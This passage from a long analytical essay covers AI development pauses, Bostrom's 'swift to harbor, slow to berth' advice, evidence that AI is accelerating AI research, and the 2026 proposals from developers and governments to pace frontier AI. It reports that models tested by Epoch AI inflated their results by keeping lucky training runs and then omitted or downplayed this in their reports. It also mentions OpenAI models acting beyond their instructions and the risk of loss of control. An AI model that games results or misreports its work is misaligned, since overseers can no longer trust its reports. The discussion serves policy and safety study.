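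Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this he means that people should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down as they scale it up and release it. He thinks a brief pause would do the most good at that last stage.

The advice is risky because it relies on people stopping when they have the most to lose by it. In the six-month example, the pause is worth ten percentage points. At the real death rate, arriving two years sooner would save about 1.5% of people, so hurrying would not be worthwhile if it made the pause even 15 percentage points less likely. Competition could easily have that effect. Judging by the race models, a developer who is only slightly ahead will find it hard to stop, and Bostrom himself puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months.

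He also warns that a badly made pause could be worse than none, and lists fourteen ways this might happen. If people pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, where fewer people can check it. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap forward when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, since each new group of decision-makers may prefer to leave the danger to the next.

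Bostrom prefers some kinds of pause to others. A developer could pause by using up its lead to take extra precautions, which needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but may continue after it stops being useful. A strict worldwide ban would stop countries from moving the work elsewhere, but would leave no place where it could ever resume. He thinks that if the United States and China were level in AI development, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

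Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail is a weak argument against pausing, though it would help in designing a pause. He gives no probabilities, and several of the failures are problems of timing or drafting that a better agreement could avoid. He also accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future people. Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI, and he was shocked that a founder of the case for protecting the long-run future had set that case aside. Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, so its implications are worth working out. He also thinks governments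 behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

That may be true, but people don't have to care about future generations as much as their own to choose a much later date. In the example with a 50% starting risk, waiting 20 years instead of nine and a half would lower the life expectancy of existing people by about a tenth, from 899 years to 807, and cut the risk of extinction from 19% to 7%. Someone who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive should wait the extra decade.

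Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because when critics call the advice reckless, he can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and the title limits it to existing people. But he then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical conclusion, and a politician is more likely to remember that phrase than its conditions. Bostrom has accepted that people may well quote the paper this way. Haggstrom is right to worry about this, but it does not make the calculation wrong.

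Another objection is that people want more than years of good life. Haggstrom guesses that an average person would probably refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but many people certainly want their children to outlive them and the world to go on. Bostrom thinks concern for other people roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument applies only to people who already exist. Bostrom agrees that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of extinction that he put off.

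Haggstrom's strongest complaint is that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a heart patient benefits from knowing the odds before deciding on surgery. This defends the calculation but doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand. The surgery comparison also fails on consent, because building superintelligence would be like performing one operation on eight billion patients, including those who refuse it. Those patients would have good reason to disagree with one another. If launch risk shrinks as in the earlier examples, someone with ten years left to live should accept any risk below about 50% today, while the healthy 20-year-old should wait.

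A successful launch also might not give most people long lives. Suppose it gave only one person in a hundred the 1,400 years and left everyone else with 40. The average would be about 54 years, and the limit in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 25%. Even that limit is misleading, because 99 people in a hundred would take the risk and gain no extra years. Bostrom's calculation with 60 years allows for a small gain in lifespan, but it doesn't cover gains that only a few people receive. His models also treat death as the worst outcome, although being ruled permanently by whoever controlled the machine might be worse.

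Some critics would rather extend lives through ordinary medicine, or by freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agrees that success in either would be a reason to wait longer, but he considers progress in longevity medicine slow so far, and few people have shown interest in being frozen. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medical work, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

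### Pausing early or late

Bostrom's preference for a late pause rests mainly on the idea that safety research becomes more productive once AGI exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when that is reason enough to wait. It models the final stretch of development, from an AI that can do all software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this stretch takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of people permanently losing control. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

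In the model, the danger in any month is

(danger of running the current AI + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every 0.69 added to S halves the danger. At the usual level of effort, a month of research removes 8.3% of the danger from all later systems, a figure chosen to fit another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. Knowledge can also lose value, since a method that works on one system may fail on a more capable one. The stock therefore changes according to

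change in S = new knowledge − d × gain in capability × S,

where d sets how quickly old knowledge fades. If d is 0.69, half of what researchers knew at the start is still useful at the end.

A lab that can pause for a fixed time has to choose between pausing sooner and pausing later. Pausing later is better if the extra protection it gives future systems is greater than the protection lost in the meantime plus any increase in the danger of the pause itself. The pause is more dangerous later because the lab is then running a more powerful AI. The table shows how the two options compare for a twelve-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research to safety.

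| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting therefore helps noticeably only if research is better later on and early knowledge also fades, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. Bostrom's windfall could be much larger than a tripling, which would strengthen the case for a later pause. Either way, a lab that pauses too late does worse than one that pauses too early, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

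A regulator may also limit how much danger a lab can create in any month, which rules out some start dates for a pause. Under the assumptions in the last row, with a limit of 0.15 a month, a pause is enough only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of what the lab learns will have faded before it builds the final systems. If it starts later, the lab will already have broken the limit. Under the stricter limit of about 0.05 a month that the paper mainly uses, no twelve-month pause of this kind is enough.

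A different plan can meet the stricter limit if knowledge keeps its value. The lab spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This leaves an 8% risk even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. If it is less than 57% as productive, no plan can meet the limit with only a year's delay. Customers would get no service for two and a half years, and a company would be unlikely to choose this plan unless forced to.

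Bostrom and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* disagree less than "late" and "early" suggest. An AI that can do all software engineering may be close to the point where Bostrom would start to slow down. Counting ordinary deaths would not change the result much either. In his model, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's delay, while the immediate pause in the first row lowers the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5%, the same pause would lower it to about 0.6%, which would still outweigh the deaths during the delay. This depends on safety research being about as productive as the model assumes.

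In Bostrom's models, an AGI that nobody has launched harms no one while researchers study it. But in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, running a powerful system is dangerous in itself, and after about month 16, another month of pausing at the usual level of safety research adds more danger than the research removes. A developer that rushes to AGI before pausing will benefit from the pause only if it can keep the system under control in the meantime.

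## 2025 and 2026: whether machines have begun to improve machines

How long people have to make AI safe depends partly on Good's second premise, that machines able to design machines would soon far surpass people. Since AI began doing a substantial part of AI research, several groups have tried to measure whether this speeds up progress.

### The condition for an intelligence explosion

Better AI can do more research, but each new discovery usually takes more work than the last. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, and it measures AI capability by how much research AI can do in a year. Let r be the number of times this capability doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles.

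If the total so far is 100 units and AI does 100 units a year, the total doubles in the first year, whatever r is.

If r is 2, capability doubles twice in that time, so AI now does 400 units a year. It needs 200 units to double the total again, which takes half a year. It then needs 400 units, but can do 1,600 a year, so the third doubling takes a quarter of a year. The waiting times add up to

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years.

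If r is 1, AI does 200 units of research in the second year and 400 in the third, so the total doubles every year. If r is ½, each doubling of research raises capability by 41%, and successive doublings take 1, 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years. After four doublings, AI is 256 times as capable if r is 2, 16 times if r is 1 and 4 times if r is ½. The four doublings take about two, four and seven years respectively.

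Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For computer chips, r seems to have been well above 1, at roughly 5 based on Thorstad's figures for how much harder each doubling became. AI software may be quite different, and r could also fall as researchers run out of easy ideas, in which case an explosion might start and then fade.

Computing power is another limit, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. In a common simple model, research effort is √(labour × computing power). If the number of chips stays the same, four times the labour gives only twice the effort. Even with r at 2, AI that could do the thinking for 400 units a year would complete only 200, and each doubling would take a year. An explosion would then require r to be above 2. More chips would help, but manufacturers would have to make them first.

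Experiments also take time. If a ten-week project includes four weeks of waiting for a model to train, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. The AI might avoid this limit by designing smaller experiments, but Davidson points out that some improvements may appear only in very large models.

Nobody has a reliable figure for r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

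### A century in a decade

Technology could advance very quickly even without an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. If human thinking grew by 4% a year, AI's would grow by 2,000%, or 21-fold. If AI now did 1% as much thinking as people, it would reach 21% of today's human total after one year and more than four times that total after two.

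Their figures for AI come from several trends. Developers were increasing the computing power used in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold each year. Better algorithms had about the same effect as tripling computing power each year, and improvements made after the main training had perhaps the same effect again. Together, these trends were equivalent to increasing computing power more than thirtyfold a year.

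MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. A constant tenfold speed-up would be enough, so their claim is weaker than a prediction of an intelligence explosion. But it depends on the trends continuing, and a 21-fold increase in thinking may produce much less than a 21-fold increase in discoveries.

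### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They used an index that combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

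METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Without that evidence, outsiders can see that Anthropic's scores have risen faster, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the cause.

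Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Suppose that computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means they must improve three times as fast as before.

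Cotra allows for a two- to three-fold speed-up in progress. Under the square-root formula, researchers' labour must then have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, as if every researcher worked ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The similarity gives the estimate some support, but Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool has made them.

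On these figures, the limits on research are already strong, because ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. Progress has accelerated anyway because labour grew so quickly. Labour would have to keep growing quickly just to maintain the new pace, since the remaining ideas are harder to find.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar extrapolation very seriously, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that developers could stop. One doubling of the pace, however, is not enough to show whether it will keep doubling or stay at the new level.

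Davidson reaches a more cautious conclusion by dividing the process into stages. Better AI has added much more research labour than Davidson expected, and research effort has improved AI slightly more than expected. The extra labour has produced results even though the supply of chips has not accelerated to match. This refutes the strongest claims that computing power limits progress, though computing power could still become a serious limit later. Davidson thinks the evidence makes an explosion more likely, but that it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, fully automated research would make progress two to three times faster, which Davidson thinks is more than people can handle.

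There are signs of faster progress at OpenAI too. The company tested 13 of its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training, and published their log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This is useful evidence because it comes from another company and doesn't depend on the usual tests. However, larger training runs or better data could also have caused the faster fall, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI's own research.

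### Longer tasks

METR also measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do, a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts it would succeed half the time. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours.

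Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At that rate, models would need another 22 months to reach tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours.

Doublings took about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, so progress is faster now, but it may no longer be accelerating. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already estimated a doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, for models released since 2024. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but the November figure is not evidence that doublings are still getting shorter.

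The horizons are less certain than the trend. METR's January task set included 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

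A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. They also need no background knowledge of a project, so METR compares models with a new employee or a freelancer. Real jobs involve colleagues and unclear goals. METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI improved at real work as quickly as at METR's tasks, its performance on real work would be only eighteen months behind. More seriously, Naam argues that the gap is widening, though the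 evidence for this at OpenAI covers only June to October.

### Work that is hard to check

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after its main training, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. It compared their work with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet.

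Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report barely mentioned the practice and Sol's left it out. A person would therefore have to check everything the models reported, which removes much of the benefit of using them.

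Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but still could not match it. They apparently had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out. But the standard was high, because the human researchers published this method only after it had worked. Many researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time would also have invented nothing useful, so the test does not show that AI did worse than a typical researcher.

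In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from studies not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the result is consistent with other evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI tried six models on eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could "not yet" replace its staff.

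In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, according to a Retraction Watch report that month. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten.

That is an extraordinary achievement in mathematics, where a computer can check a suitably written proof and people can throw away the failures. If the model had instead written 4,000 reports on which new directions AI research should take, and an expert needed a week to judge each one, finding the good ones would have taken about 77 years of work.

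Checking results also helps developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can score the attempts quickly. Newsroom America notes that the method is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because success is poorly defined and may take a long time to confirm. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

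AI research mixes both kinds of work. A computer can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but someone still has to decide whether the method is worth pursuing and whether the measurement means anything. This may be why AI can speed up Anthropic's research so much while failing at complete projects. AI could probably keep accelerating research for some time with people making those decisions, but the people would eventually limit the pace if AI never learned to make the decisions well.

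### Does society set the pace?

Even very capable AI may change the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

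History gives this argument a good deal of support. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but many gained little from them until they rebuilt their factories decades later so that each machine could have its own motor. A hospital with an AI doctor would similarly have to decide who was liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade patients to accept the advice, however good the model was.

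Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that people can verify and its performance on open-ended work. The Epoch AI and Kirgis results support this. They recommend reforming institutions, and think the most neglected defence against AI's dangers is society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital that could keep treating patients after a cyberattack would be safer whether superintelligence arrived in two years or not at all.

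The main reply is that AI research inside a company does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. An AI company can write code, run it on its own computers and measure the result without persuading a hospital to adopt it or getting a law changed. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that companies serious about winning the race are trying to automate AI research first, and have little reason to automate anything else except to raise or earn money. If so, slow change elsewhere is poor evidence of how quickly AI is improving inside these companies.

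Even if this reply is right, the companies still depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and investment, and they must decide how far to trust research that nobody on their staff fully understands. But it is a strong answer to anyone who expects slow adoption to give people time to prepare. Adoption may delay the benefits of superintelligence much more than the dangers, because a new drug must go through trials, while a machine that escaped its developer's control would act without approval. Kapoor and colleagues could still answer that a machine needs power in the world to do great harm, and that resilient institutions would make that power harder to get.

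### Problems that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave every problem except alignment for superintelligence to solve. Waiting makes sense for a problem like curing a rare disease, which will be no harder to solve later and which superintelligence would greatly help to solve. But some problems will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to defend against them. Weaker AI might, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon.

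Other problems become harder to solve with time. Two rivals who each have an even chance of building superintelligence first might both agree to share its benefits, but once one has won, it has nothing to gain from such an agreement. Institutions also take time to change. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after it had passed its trials, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least fifteen days in advance. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

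Leaders would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day. AI advisers could help leaders understand their choices, but the leaders would still need time to read the advice and agree with one another.

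People's choices now can also affect who gets superintelligent help and how soon. A government that forbids its officials to use advanced AI may be unable to use a superintelligence when it needs one. If one company controls the only superintelligence, everyone else will have to hope that the company chooses to help them.

As Ord argued, people who prepare early may work on the wrong problem because they can't see it clearly. This is a good reason not to write detailed laws for machines that nobody has built, but a much weaker one against agreements to share power or faster emergency procedures, which would be useful in many futures. How much preparation can safely wait also depends on r. If progress slows once AI does the research, people may have years in which AI can help them prepare but is still too weak to take over. If progress speeds up, that period could last only months, and most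 of the institutions they will need would have to exist before it begins.

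## June to December 2026: developers and governments try to slow down

In June 2026 the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models began asking for ways to slow down. Anthropic wrote on 4 June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, because AI was improving so quickly that people might lose control of it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. Few companies will stop unless they can check that their rivals have stopped too. Anthropic continued its own work in the meantime.

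OpenAI had argued a day earlier that "democratic governments", rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules. Soon afterwards, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. They also name an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expect that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They think people need such AI to solve alignment in time, but it would speed up other AI research as well. OpenAI was already building it, while the international organisation was only a suggestion.

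### The July letter and AI 2040

In July more than 1,100 employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other companies' founders and chief scientists, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics accused the signers of posturing, of being naive about China, and of inviting rules that would protect their own companies from competition. They also asked why the signers wanted the government to stop work that they could stop themselves.

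The last complaint is fair to a chief executive, who could at least slow down his own company, though his rivals would keep racing. It is much less fair to an engineer. However, the letter asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and nobody who signed it promised to use them.

The AI Futures Project had recently published a plan for using such tools, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which countries agree to pace AI development together before the United States passes serious rules of its own. After the letter, its members spent most of a week working out how the United States could act first. Their *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. It offers four kinds of rule, starting with the simplest.

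| Rule | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | Staff could still make models cheaper to run, and store up data for later training |
| Limits on computing power | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Much research improves both safety and capability |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Inspectors must decide what counts as AI research |
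| Risk limit | Keep the danger they create below a set level, such as 1% a month | Assessors have to estimate a risk that nobody has observed |

The limits would leave companies only 5% of their computing power for making models more capable. Companies would publish their safety research because a regulator can't easily tell it apart from other research. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would have to share the improvements with every competitor, so it would gain little.

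A limit of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each created that much danger, the chance of a catastrophe would pass 40% in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project gives 40% as an example of how low the United States might get the risk while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. These two figures are guesses, but they explain why the group treats American rules as only a first step. It points out that American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If the guesses are even roughly right, a country that slows down only as much as its lead allows is still taking a risk that no regulator would accept in any other field.

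### Pauses and promises in the autumn

OpenAI paused training twice during these months, after models acted beyond their instructions. The September pause covered training and testing of the company's most capable models and came "at a real competitive cost", according to its statement in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI later cited this experience when it argued that, without shared rules, a careful company falls behind a careless one.

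In mid-September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every company to let outside evaluators work inside it, and democratic governments and the industry to set the pace of AI development together. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power.

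Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but did not want Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, so a slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit it very well. This is a good reason to have someone else write the rules and check that companies follow them, but not to reject the rules, which could suit Anthropic and still be right.

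*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress followed his lead. But Trump did agree to share some information. When China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents. The hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, but it might keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, as the telegraph link between Washington and Moscow was meant to do after the Cuban missile crisis.

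The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Altman describes it as an agreement by the AI companies to establish standards and best practices for safety, and Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The agreement is weaker than an actual standard because the companies still have to settle what the standard will require. Later proposals could still build on the Accord, and Altman presented OpenAI's November figures as a way of carrying it out.

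Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it would apply to systems people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement.

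That month Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay did not commit China to anything, but it weakens the claim that only Westerners worry about losing control, and an American negotiator could quote it to Chinese officials.

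### What Anthropic did on 30 November

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law and described steps Anthropic had taken without one. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No safety or security incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

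*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, but customers kept the models they already had. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

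Amodei's law would rest on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test the models, and the government can block one that is too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
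4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government blocks models that reach a given level of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

States could pass stricter laws than the federal one. A company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

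The fourth principle deals directly with an intelligence explosion. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human involvement, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so a law has to set a limit, and a waiting period is easier to define than a forbidden degree of automation. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of even the shorter period Amodei wants the law to impose. This is understandable, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage, but it also shows that a company will do much less voluntarily than it thinks everyone should do.

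### How much time this buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, six weeks is about 0.4 of a doubling. If all progress stopped for that long, models that can do 27-hour tasks would stay at that level instead of reaching 35 hours.

But progress did not stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. On the scale of the last example, the models would be at 27 hours instead of about 27 and a half.

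The two figures are so far apart because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its research. Its staff and their AI agents can keep looking for better methods, test them on small models, and give existing models more training. In January they can use what they have found, so the new model may be better than one started in November, and the company will recover some of the lost time. The chips reserved for the run can presumably do other work until then. Other developers have not agreed to delay anything.

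If Lifland is right, the delay also sets Anthropic back much less than Amodei implies, because three days of progress is a small part of a lead measured in months. But the delay still gives Anthropic at least six more weeks to protect the weights and work on alignment before it trains a stronger model. Moving 100 people to that work could be more valuable than the delay itself, particularly if they stay after January.

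Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a greater effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait applies again to every new model. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If each model lets researchers work one and a half times as fast as the last, then in 14 days with the old model they do 14 days' work when they could have done 21. They then need almost five days with the new model to do the missing seven days' work. After six such models, they are four weeks behind.

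This kind of rule delays research very little if fears of an explosion turn out to be mistaken. If a new model made researchers only 5% faster, waiting two weeks for it would set them back less than a day. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research therefore have little reason to oppose a waiting period, as the AI Futures Project had pointed out in the summer. The rule delays research substantially only if research is accelerating sharply, which is when people would most want to slow it.

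Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's proposed law would delay fully automated research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland wants a longer wait. In the summer, the AI Futures Project suggested nine months, which is three times the longest period Amodei proposes as a starting point, though Amodei would let an agency extend that period.

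### A limit on intelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

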